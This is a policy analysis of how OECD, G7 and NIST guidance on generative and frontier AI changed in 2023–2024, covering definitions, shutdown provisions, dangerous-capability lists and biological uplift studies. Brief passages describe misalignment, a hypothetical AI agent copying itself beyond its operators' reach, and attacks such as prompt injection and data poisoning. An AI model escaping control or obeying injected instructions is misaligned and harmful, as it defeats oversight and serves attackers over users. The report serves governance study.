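# How the OECD, the G7 and NIST revised their trustworthy-AI guidance for generative and frontier AI, 2023–2024

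## What are these instruments, and what did they say about safety before ChatGPT?

Between October 2023 and July 2024, three public bodies wrote or revised voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence to take account of systems like ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD amended its AI Principles twice, in November 2023 and May 2024. NIST, the US standards agency, added a supplement on generative AI to its January 2023 risk framework.

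The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum in which 38 governments, mostly of wealthy democracies, compare policies and agree on common standards. Its AI Principles, part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), address governments and "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, from the team that designs it to the firm that runs it. A Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike an OECD Decision, which binds members. It carries a political commitment, and the states that sign up (the "Adherents") are expected to do their best to follow it. Forty-two countries signed up in May 2019, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Saudi Arabia has since become one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD, as Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins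 OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* reports.

The G7 is an informal group of seven large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, of October 2023, has a much narrower audience. It is "voluntary guidance" for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", whether they are companies, universities or public bodies. Before 2023 the G7 had no such code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) describes the package that contains the code as the first of its kind that G7 leaders agreed on. In the preamble, the leaders present the code as building on the OECD Principles, and as something for developers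 to follow while governments work out more lasting rules.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance, much of it on cybersecurity. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a framework for managing the risks of AI. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for any organisation, in any sector, that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The 2024 supplement is a "profile", NIST's term for an application of the general framework to one technology or setting.

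The OECD and NIST, which took the term from the OECD, both count a hospital that buys scheduling software and a laboratory that trains one of the world's largest models as "AI actors". The G7 wrote its code only for organizations like the laboratory. Leaving out protection against model theft would therefore be a strange omission in the G7 code, but not in the OECD Principles.

### Some vocabulary

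All three bodies use a policy framing called *trustworthy AI*, in which they list qualities that an AI system should have and ask people to look after all of them. Safety is one of these qualities, along with others such as fairness, transparency and accountability. For a program that sorts job applications, looking after them means checking whether it treats men and women alike, whether a rejected applicant can find out why, and who answers for its mistakes.

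*Soft law* means rules that states or organisations endorse but no court enforces. The OECD Principles are an influential example. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their own legislation, regulation or guidance, so wording that diplomats agreed on because it was not binding can become part of a statute.

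*Generative AI* produces text, images, sound, video or code, as when ChatGPT drafts a letter. Such products are usually built on a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple programs, though it wasn't built specifically for any of these tasks. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since ceased to be one. The G7 uses the term "advanced AI systems".

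*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter from five researchers to NIST, gives an example. A social media company sets its recommendation algorithm to maximise engagement, and the algorithm learns to serve people extremist content and disinformation because that keeps them engaged. The algorithm has met its literal goal, but with a result the company never wanted. The company can still switch it off. In a *loss of control*, people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. This would happen if an AI agent copied itself onto servers beyond its operators' reach, since turning off the original would not stop the copy.

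### The OECD Principles of 2019

The OECD adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019 and describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than fifty experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities had prepared it in four meetings, the last in February 2019. That month OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator that few people outside the field noticed.

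The definition of an AI system in the OECD's original text belongs to that moment. It covers machines that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions in the service of "human-defined objectives". A credit-scoring program fits exactly. A chatbot's essay fits less well, being none of the three in any obvious sense. The objectives, moreover, come from people by definition, which left the drafters without a word for an aim that a system picks up in training and that no one set. (NIST's adaptation of the definition, in January 2023, already lacked "human-defined". NIST gave no reason in the framework.)

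The first half of the Recommendation sets out five principles. Principle 1.1 covers inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; 1.2 human-centred values and fairness; 1.3 transparency and explainability; 1.4 robustness, security and safety; and 1.5 accountability. The second half advises governments to invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem of data and infrastructure, shape policy so that AI can move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for a changing labour market, and co-operate across borders. It barely mentions safety, using "safe" once about sharing data and "safety" once about people at work.

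Principle 1.4 therefore contains nearly all of the OECD's guidance on safety. The OECD wrote that AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", and that they should work properly and not pose "unreasonable safety risk" under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". To support this, AI actors should ensure traceability, which means keeping track of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system so that people can later find out why it behaved as it did. They should also manage risk systematically in every phase of the system's life, with attention to privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

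The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, refers to consumer protection law for what counts as an "unreasonable" safety risk, and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI. It mentions cars and home appliances. The standard is sensible for such products, because regulators have decades of accidents to compare with, but it gives much less guidance on a technology with no accident record. It also accepts that some risk is reasonable without indicating how much. The 2019 wording of Principle 1.4 did not cover stopping or overriding a system, which the OECD added in 2024.

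The 2019 text comes closest to human control in principle 1.2, which is about rights. Under it, AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and to that end should put in place "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context and the state of the art. The Recommendation does not define "human determination". Judging by its place in the principle on rights, it probably means that a person should be able to decide the matter, as when a bank clerk overrules a program that has refused someone a loan. This protects the person affected by the decision. The 2019 principles have no clause on the separate matter of an operator's power to halt a machine that misbehaves.

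Within weeks, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers (2019), meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, in June, attached "G20 AI Principles" to their statement, with the OECD's text on safety and human determination unchanged. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. The ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note" of the advice to governments, which in diplomatic language is a much weaker endorsement. At the Osaka summit later that month, the G20 leaders welcomed the principles, which they called "non-binding".

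### NIST's framework of January 2023

NIST published its framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, but did most of the drafting before ChatGPT's release. According to the archived copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST issued the first request for information in July 2021 and the two full drafts in March and August 2022.

NIST's framework is also much more of a working manual than the OECD's few pages. Its core has four functions, which NIST divides into 72 short descriptions of what an organisation should have in place. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and a culture of attention to risk. Under Map, the organisation writes down what a system is for, who will use it and where, and whom it might hurt. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks it has mapped. Under Manage, it decides what to do about those risks, including whether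 to go ahead. NIST expects most users to set up Govern, then start on Map, and to make a first go/no-go decision when Map is complete.

The tests under Measure follow NIST's list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. They are safety; fairness, which includes managing harmful bias; protection of privacy; validity and reliability; security and resilience; explainability and interpretability; and accountability and transparency. NIST warns that these characteristics can conflict and that organisations will have to balance them according to the context of use.

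NIST took its definition of "safe" from an international technical standard, which says that under defined conditions a system should not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. It advises organisations to learn from safety practice in transport and healthcare. The practical measures it lists include simulation, real-time monitoring and "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems" that do not behave as expected. Under outcome 2.4 of the Manage function, somebody should also have the responsibility and the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results do not match its intended use. NIST included shutdown in its guidance more than a year before the OECD did.

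The strongest sentence in the framework covers the development of AI as well as its use, and has no equivalent in the 2019 OECD text. NIST wrote that when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. NIST's examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

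The Berkeley researchers quoted the August 2022 draft of this sentence and urged NIST to keep it, noting that older NIST guidance on risk assessment already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect". NIST kept the sentence but broadened it in some ways and weakened it in others. It dropped "some" from the opening "In some cases" and put "such as" before the examples, so that they no longer form a closed list. But it also changed "the highest risk" to an "unacceptable" one, and allowed work to resume once risks were "sufficiently managed" rather than "sufficiently mitigated". The last change may have been only editorial, but the framework lists four ways to respond to a risk, which are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it, so in its terms a developer who has accepted a risk has managed it.

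In January 2023 NIST, a US government agency, said in its framework that development of an AI system should stop when the risks are unacceptable. It left each organisation to decide which risks are unacceptable, explicitly declining to prescribe a level of risk tolerance. It also didn't define "catastrophic", a word it used only once, in that statement. The statement appears in the introductory part of the framework. The corresponding item among the 72 outcomes in the core calls only for a determination of whether development or deployment should proceed, so a developer could work through the whole core without reading that some risks should stop the work.

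Version 1.0 is still current, though NIST lists it as under revision. According to NIST's site, the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction does not cover the passages on shutdown or catastrophic risk.

### Systems with a known purpose

The OECD and NIST texts share an assumption that was reasonable at the time, and following two systems through NIST's functions shows it most clearly.

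The maker of the program that sorts job applications can write down its purpose (to rank applicants), its users (personnel departments) and the people at risk (applicants, especially those from groups underrepresented in the training data). Testers can then measure things such as error rates and differences between groups. If the results go wrong, everyone knows what the program was supposed to do, so it can be withdrawn for failing to do it. NIST's first example of a possible profile is one for hiring.

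With GPT-3, the procedure stalls at the first step. The Map 1.1 outcome calls for the system's intended purposes and the settings in which people will deploy it, but these could be whatever GPT-3's customers think of. The definition of validation NIST uses is confirming that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application", and GPT-3 has no specific use. The shutdown provision is also hard to apply, because it depends on results "inconsistent with intended use" and hardly any result is inconsistent with a use that general.

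The Berkeley letter raised this in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Its signatories named GPT-3, BERT and CLIP as multi-purpose models and warned that focusing on a single intended use could hide both benefits and dangers. They asked NIST to write "purposes" and "uses" in the plural. The final Map 1.1 includes both "intended purposes" and "potentially beneficial uses". This helps a little, but someone still has to be in a position to list the purposes.

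NIST recognised the problem. It observed that developers often have no information about how others will use their systems, and that failures are harder to predict in large pre-trained models with "emergent properties", abilities or behaviours that nobody designed. In an appendix, it listed generative AI among the risks that existing guidance could not handle. It also mentioned large language models as a possible subject for a later profile, but it did not yet have a method for them.

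The OECD's version of the assumption appears in the phrase "foreseeable use or misuse". A carmaker can foresee that people will drive too fast, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to foresee most of what people do with language. Some of the danger also does not depend on use in this sense. A model that can help someone make a weapon has that ability before anyone deploys it, whatever purpose its developer has written down.

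## How was each text revised, and by whom?

In the spring of 2023 all three bodies turned to generative AI, whose purposes nobody could list in advance. The OECD published an analysis of large language models in April, the G7 launched a process on generative AI in May, and NIST set up a working group in June. The governments behind these efforts were largely the same. Every G7 country belongs to the OECD, and the United States took part in all three efforts.

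### The G7: May to December 2023

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and the leaders launched the "Hiroshima Process on Generative AI" in May, the month they met in Hiroshima. The OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire and in September produced a stocktaking report on the risks and opportunities they saw and the policies they were pursuing. The OECD's (2024) *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* lists disinformation and privacy among their priorities.

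On 7 September the G7's digital and technology ministers announced that they would write guiding principles and a code of conduct. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks regulation, they planned to cover safety measures, searches for vulnerabilities, reporting on what systems can do, and risk management plans. Much of the final outline was therefore in place seven weeks before publication. By then several leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which the code resembles in places.

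The G7 leaders welcomed both documents on 30 October in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). President Biden signed the executive order that led to NIST's profile the same day, and the UK's AI Safety Summit opened two days later.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* and its code of conduct are easy to confuse because they have nearly the same title and eleven points each. The principles are brief. The code builds on them, turning them into eleven actions and adding practical detail. For example, under both documents developers should test their systems for risks, but only the code specifies which risks.

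The CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, lists the topics of the eleven actions:

1. identifying risks
2. monitoring for vulnerabilities after release
3. public reporting
4. sharing information
5. governance and risk management
6. security controls
7. content provenance, meaning technical evidence of where a piece of content came from
8. safety research
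9. using AI on global challenges
10. technical standards
11. safeguards for the data that goes into a system

Most of these are measures a company can apply to a model or around it. Using AI to address global challenges is different because it concerns the technology's purpose, and a developer could ignore it without making any system less safe.

The G7 had addressed the principles to organisations "developing and using" advanced systems, but it wrote the code for developers alone. In December, the ministers agreed on a "Comprehensive Policy Framework", which the leaders then endorsed. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list its four elements: the OECD's questionnaire-based report on generative AI, the guiding principles (now with a version for all AI actors), the code, and joint projects.

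The G7's process put some limits on the code. Its members had to agree, and they started far apart. On the eve of publication, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post contrasted the EU, which was leading on regulation, with Japan and the United States, which were more hands-off. All of them could sign voluntary guidance. They also had only about five months. In their statement welcoming the finished texts, the G7 leaders told ministers to consult academics, civil society, companies and governments outside the group, so much of the outreach was still to come.

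The G7 called its principles a "non-exhaustive list" and a "living document", and the leaders promised to review and update both the principles and the code of conduct as necessary, so the G7 had not necessarily rejected a concept that was missing in October 2023.

### The OECD changes a definition: November 2023

On 8 November, nine days after the G7 statement, the OECD's governing Council replaced one definition in its Recommendation, that of an "AI system". This definition determines which systems the Recommendation covers. The Digital Policy Committee, which handles AI policy for member governments, had approved the new wording on 16 October.

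| | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | no mention | the system "infers, from the input it receives" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Change over time | no mention | "adaptiveness after deployment" |

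The OECD added "content" to the definition of an AI system to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI, and the definition now clearly covers outputs such as a chatbot's essay. It replaced "real" with "physical" for clarity and to match other international texts. The words about adaptiveness cover systems that keep changing after people start using them.

The change to the objectives matters more for safety. A spam filter has an explicit objective, which is to catch spam. A chatbot trained on thousands of examples of good answers infers from them what makes an answer good, and may end up with an objective its trainers never wrote down. Adding "implicit" gave the OECD a word for such objectives. The new definition is still not a provision on misalignment, because an implicit objective can be harmless and a definition places no duty on anyone. The OECD describes its goal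 simply as setting out what is considered an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation".

The OECD changed one definition in November 2023, although a review of the whole text was due within months. To explain the timing, it refers only to a "window of opportunity" in 2023. The EU was then in the last stages of negotiating its AI Act, which later used the new definition, as did the Council of Europe's convention on AI. A later change would probably have come too late for both. On 15 December, the OECD published an explanatory memorandum on how to read the definition.

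### The OECD reviews the rest: December 2023 to May 2024

The wider review was planned before ChatGPT appeared. In 2019 the Council asked for a report within five years on how governments were applying the Recommendation and whether it was still relevant. The Digital Policy Committee prepared the report through its Working Party on AI Governance, where government delegates discuss AI.

The OECD learned what governments were doing mainly from its database of national AI policies, which by January 2024 held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. It also sent a questionnaire to the working party's delegates in December 2023 to find out what governments thought. It took the questions about advanced AI from a questionnaire it had prepared for the G7.

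Governments were asked to choose the five greatest opportunities of generative AI. They most often chose productivity gains, followed by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. The top risks they identified were cybersecurity threats and disinformation. Most also saw bias and discrimination, and threats to safety, as major risks.

These rankings rest on very few answers. The OECD's chart notes list seventeen respondents for the question on opportunities and seven for the question on risks, when 46 countries had signed up to the Recommendation. Yet the OECD wrote that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks. Both questions belonged to the same questionnaire, so "seven" may be a misprint for "seventeen", but even seventeen would be well under half of the 46. The respondents also picked their five risks from a ready-made list. Three of them added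 others (threats to security, social polarisation, and threats to human rights and democratic processes), but the results don't show how governments would have rated a risk that the list left out.

The questionnaire also covered policy priorities for advanced AI. "Governance" ranked first for both importance and urgency, and the "responsible use" of generative AI also ranked at the top for importance. Next came the safety of people, the "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values", and data governance. So some governments were telling the OECD in early 2024 that alignment was important for policy, but the word does not appear in any of the changes the OECD then proposed.

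Opinions differed on whether the Principles were enough. Several governments thought addressing the risks would also require regulation. Some had trouble turning such general statements into practical measures, and others suggested checking whether the Principles suited frontier and foundation models. One government, which the OECD does not name, wanted more work on how effective the Principles were against the risks of frontier AI. It also called for additional standards and assurance techniques (ways of checking that a system is as safe as its developer claims).

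The OECD nevertheless concluded that the Recommendation "continues to be fit for purpose overall". It had reviewed the ten principles one at a time, asking whether each was still relevant and whether its wording needed changes. It found that all ten were still relevant and that most could use an addition. This was a reasonable way to maintain a text that dozens of countries had already built into their national strategies. But the OECD had to fit any new idea into a principle from 2019, and the method had no natural point for asking whether frontier AI needed a principle of its own.

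The revised Recommendation accordingly has the same structure as before, and most of the changes are additions:

- Principle 1.2, on human rights, now covers disinformation, as well as uses of a system outside its intended purpose. It also has a much longer title, which mentions privacy.
- Principle 1.3, on transparency, now includes information about a system's capabilities and limitations.
- Principle 1.4, on safety, gained a passage on information integrity and, after the debate about loss of control at the UK summit, one on overriding or retiring systems.
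- Principle 1.5, on accountability, took over the passages on traceability and risk management, which had been part of principle 1.4. The OECD's reason was that both apply to all the principles. It also added responsible business conduct and co-operation with suppliers and users.

The OECD expanded its advice to governments to cover open-source tools, social protection for workers who lose their jobs, and co-operation between jurisdictions to make their AI rules compatible. It also extended its definition of "AI knowledge" to include knowing how to manage risks.

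The Digital Policy Committee approved the revised text on 4 April 2024. The EU planned to sign up to it, and none of its member states' delegations expressed reservations about the substance when they examined the text on 23 April, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ministers adopted the revised text on 3 May. The next report on the Recommendation is due within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years. That schedule is normal for a diplomatic text but very slow for frontier AI, which advanced from GPT-2 to beyond GPT-4 within five years.

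### NIST: June 2023 to July 2024

NIST began its revision in June 2023 by launching a public working group on generative AI to build on the risk framework it had published that January. The group was open to volunteer technical experts from the public and private sectors and eventually had more than 2,500 members.

The legal mandate came afterwards, when President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, to have NIST develop a "companion resource" for generative AI to accompany the framework. NIST decided to base it on the work its volunteers were already doing and on responses to a public request for information that it issued in December. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

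The group had four topics. *Governance* covers an organisation's own rules and responsibilities for generative AI, including how it handles systems bought from others. *Content provenance* covers watermarks and similar ways of recording where text, images or data came from. *Pre-deployment testing* includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. *Incident disclosure* means recording and sharing what went wrong.

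These topics shaped the result more than the list of risks did. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) acknowledges that the group's focus was "limited to four primary considerations" and that the suggested actions mainly address them. NIST could therefore name a risk without having much to suggest about it. For the risk that a model will reveal personal data, for example, the suggested actions include documenting the training data and testing the outputs. A new method of training models not to memorise the data would be harder to place under any of the four topics.

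NIST released the draft on 29 April 2024, 180 days after the executive order, along with three others; together the four ran to more than 200 pages. The draft listed 12 risks, as the law firm Hunton noted in *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order* describes it as a list of 13 risks and more than 400 actions. Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who called NIST "notoriously underfunded, understaffed" and its work under a six-month deadline "really quite heroic". Toner did not think the drafts were meant to be comprehensive and described them as "laying more bricks in the wall".

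The public had less than five weeks, until 2 June, to comment. NIST (2024) lists about 80 submissions. Commenters included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as trade associations, banks, music publishers, a group of state attorneys general and several organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR AI. Anyone could comment and the comments were public, so NIST's process was more open at this stage than the OECD's, in which government delegates filled in the questionnaire and a committee approved the text. Outsiders can also compare what people asked NIST for with what they got. For instance, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) asked for misalignment to be a separate risk category, but the final list has no such category.

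The final version appeared on 26 July, 270 days after the order. It has 12 risks and "just over 200 actions", according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. NIST had removed about half of the actions in just under three months, and it gave no reason in the announcement. The shorter list is not necessarily weaker, since few organisations could work through 400 suggestions, but NIST also dropped a feature that would have helped them choose. Miller reports that the draft had marked some categories as "foundational", meaning the minimum that an organisation should do.

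The twelve risks stayed much the same, apart from some regrouping of hateful and toxic content. In the final order, they are:

1. information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. confabulation, NIST's word for false statements that a system presents with confidence
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
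6. harmful bias or homogenisation, meaning outputs that are too much alike
7. human-AI configuration, which covers things like relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration, meaning problems with data, models or software from other suppliers

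NIST grouped the actions by the outcomes of its 2023 framework, not by risk. For example, outcome 4.3 under the Govern function is that an organisation has practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information. The profile repeats this outcome and suggests three actions for it. One is to set the minimum contents of an incident report, such as the date, the system, a description and who was affected. NIST tagged this action "Information Security", which links it to the list of risks, and noted below the table which kinds of staff the outcome concerns. A reader who wants the actions for one risk has to collect them from tables spread over more than thirty pages. NIST left out the framework outcomes for which the working group's topics had produced nothing, and may add them later.

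NIST also restricted the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing, and did not consider "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. On the day the final profile came out, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published a first draft of guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use" foundation models, which people can use for both good and harm. This draft, NIST AI 800-1, offers developers seven approaches to preventing deliberate harm such as the development of biological weapons. The profile covers such subjects relatively briefly, perhaps because the agency had divided the work between the two documents.

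### Borrowed wording

The three bodies drew on one another's work. NIST already used the OECD's term "AI actors", and in its profile it recommends the OECD's AI incidents monitor as a place to look for known problems. The OECD noticed that NIST described an AI system's life cycle more simply, as a single list of stages, and adopted a similar description in 2024. It also cited NIST's framework, the EU's proposed AI Act and the priorities of G7 members as reasons to put privacy in the title of principle 1.2. In the revised Recommendation, the OECD changed "bias" to "harmful bias", the term NIST was already using in 2023, although it did not name NIST as the source.

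The OECD and NIST also took some ideas from the UK's summit. The OECD referred to the summit when it proposed the passage on overriding AI systems. NIST suggested that readers could sort its twelve risks into malfunctions, malicious use and risks to society as a whole. It based this scheme partly on the interim scientific report on AI safety that the summit had commissioned, which came out in May 2024, between NIST's draft and its final version.

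This borrowing makes the texts easier to use together, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than if three groups had reached the same view separately. For example, the G7 and the OECD both gave disinformation a high priority after asking overlapping groups of governments some of the same questions, in questionnaires prepared by the OECD.

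## Which dangerous capabilities do they name?

A *dangerous capability* is a model ability that could enable severe harm. The G7 listed help with weapons, cyberattacks and interference with infrastructure. NIST described weapons and cyberattacks as risks, and assessed how much the models of the time could contribute to a biological attack. The OECD named no capability and wrote about "misuse" in general.

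### The G7 list and its American source

Most of the G7's list comes from promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. Seven companies agreed in July to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Under the first commitment, companies red-team their new models and pay "significant attention" to five subjects when they design the tests. The White House also said in July that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

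The G7 published its code three months later. Action 1 has a list of seven risks, and the first five cover the same subjects as the American list, in the same order. (One of the five, on models that copy themselves, has more to do with loss of control than with misuse.)

| | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "significant attention" | "attention", "as appropriate" |
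| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" |
| Cyberattacks | "Cyber capabilities" | "Offensive cyber capabilities" |
| Physical systems | "the capacity to control physical systems" | the same, and to "interfere with critical infrastructure" |
| Chain reaction | no mention | effects on "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" |

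The White House and G7 texts both cover the ways a system might "lower barriers to entry" for weapons. This is a sensible standard, because a model that corrects a beginner's mistakes as they happen might help a lot, while one that recites a chemistry textbook adds little for a trained chemist who owns the book. The G7 added nuclear weapons and the phrase "including for non-state actors", which directs testers to consider terrorist groups and individuals. It otherwise followed the White House wording so closely that the missing comma in its "design acquisition" (the White House has "design, acquisition") looks like a copying slip.

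In the cyber item, the G7 changed "aid" to "enable" and kept the White House's caveat word for word. The caveat, which has no equivalent in the weapons item, is that such capabilities can have "useful defensive applications" and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. But the caveat also gives developers a ready reason to release a model that has done alarmingly well in the tests, and the G7 offered no way to judge when the defensive value is large enough.

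The next item concerns models that can use tools and interact with other systems. A model with access to a waterworks' control software can switch off a pump, whereas a model that only writes text can just give bad advice about it. The G7 turned this into an item on health and safety and added critical infrastructure, a term it did not define but which governments generally use for services such as electricity, water and hospitals. The cyber item would already cover someone who attacks a power grid with a model's help. The new words also cover accidents, such as an AI agent shutting down a pumping station by mistake.

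The "chain reaction" item, which has no counterpart in the commitments, describes how harm spreads, whatever the cause, more than it describes a capability. If every hospital in a city used the same model to dispatch ambulances, one hospital could cope with a failure by borrowing from its neighbours, but not if their systems failed at the same time. Red-teamers who examine only the model would miss this danger, because it depends on how many people rely on the model. The G7 did not suggest a test. Just below the list, it asks organisations to address "in particular systemic risks", but it does not define that term either. The chain reaction item is probably the best clue to what it meant.

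The G7's list is longer than the American one, but the instruction is weaker. Companies told the White House that they would "ensure" significant attention to each subject. The G7 code asks them to attend to the risks only "as appropriate", so a developer that decides biology is irrelevant to its model can skip that item. The code does apply to more models, because it makes no exception for existing products. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful" than anything on the market in July 2023, which left out GPT-4 and Claude 2.

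The G7 also dropped a reference to dangerous capabilities from its guidance on public reporting. The White House wanted companies' reports to include safety evaluations "in areas such as dangerous capabilities", as far as they could responsibly disclose them. The corresponding item in the G7 code mentions only risks to safety, security, society and human rights. Action 4 of the code does mention dangerous capabilities, as a subject on which developers should share information with one another, governments and researchers.

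The G7 was firmer in the preamble, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse" or pose substantial risks to safety and security. This comes close to a prohibition, but the G7 did not set a level of capability at which a system becomes unacceptable. A developer therefore cannot tell from a test result whether its system is acceptable.

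### NIST on weapons and cyberattacks

NIST explained the risks at more length than the G7. Its first entry covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the same four kinds the G7 lists. NIST titled the entry "CBRN Information" in its April 2024 draft, as quoted in comments from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), and changed the title to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" in the final version.

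The longer title suits what NIST calls *biological design tools*, specialised AI systems trained on scientific data. Unlike a chatbot, which mainly draws on what people have already written, such a tool may propose a molecule that nobody has described. NIST warned that these tools might add to what text-based models can do, and recommended assessing the tools' potential for harm as they improve. The G7 code may not cover them, because a small specialised tool is not obviously one of "the most advanced AI systems".

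Despite its title, the entry is mostly about chemistry and biology, and NIST wrote nothing specific about nuclear or radiological weapons. NIST cited recent research finding that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning a biological attack, and concluded that the models in those studies did not substantially increase the likelihood of one. It added that producing a weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure, and that AI's effect would depend on "what the key barriers for malicious actors are". A chatbot could remove the barrier if the main difficulty is finding information, but may help much less if it is laboratory skill.

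NIST decided to leave "speculative risks" out of the profile, and a strict reading of that rule might have excluded the CBRN entry. The entry opens with "In the future", and the evidence NIST cited suggested that the effect so far was small. One justification for keeping it is NIST's definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with the size of the harm. The same reasoning would have let in other unlikely but very harmful events.

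NIST's entry on information security describes two problems. One is that AI makes attacks easier. NIST cited reports that language models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. "Some" was fair in mid-2024 but is a large understatement now. The other problem is that AI systems are themselves targets. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page follows them. In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The G7 dealt with offensive capabilities in action 1 and the protection of systems in action 6. NIST put both under one heading, so readers have to read a suggested action tagged "Information Security" to learn which problem it addresses.

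None of NIST's twelve risks is about critical infrastructure or chain reactions, but NIST, unlike the G7, described a mechanism that could produce a chain reaction. It used the term "algorithmic monocultures" for many organisations relying on the same algorithm for important decisions, which makes them prone to fail together. It also warned that a foundation model can be a single point of failure for the products that people build on it. An organisation could respond by checking how many of its suppliers depend on the same model.

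### The studies behind "minimal assistance"

NIST relied partly on two experiments from early 2024 for its judgement on biological attacks, and linked to both. In each, researchers looked for *uplift*, the improvement that comes from having a language model, by comparing people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play malicious groups planning an attack. In the four scenarios, the planners belonged to groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models each. Three more teams, with different mixes of expertise, also had a model, which made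 15 teams in total. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

Experts in biology and security then scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a viability score using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, which makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

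Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. But with four teams in one group and eleven in the other, only a very large effect would have been significant. They thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. They used models from the summer of 2023 and did not measure how far these fell short of what an attacker would need.

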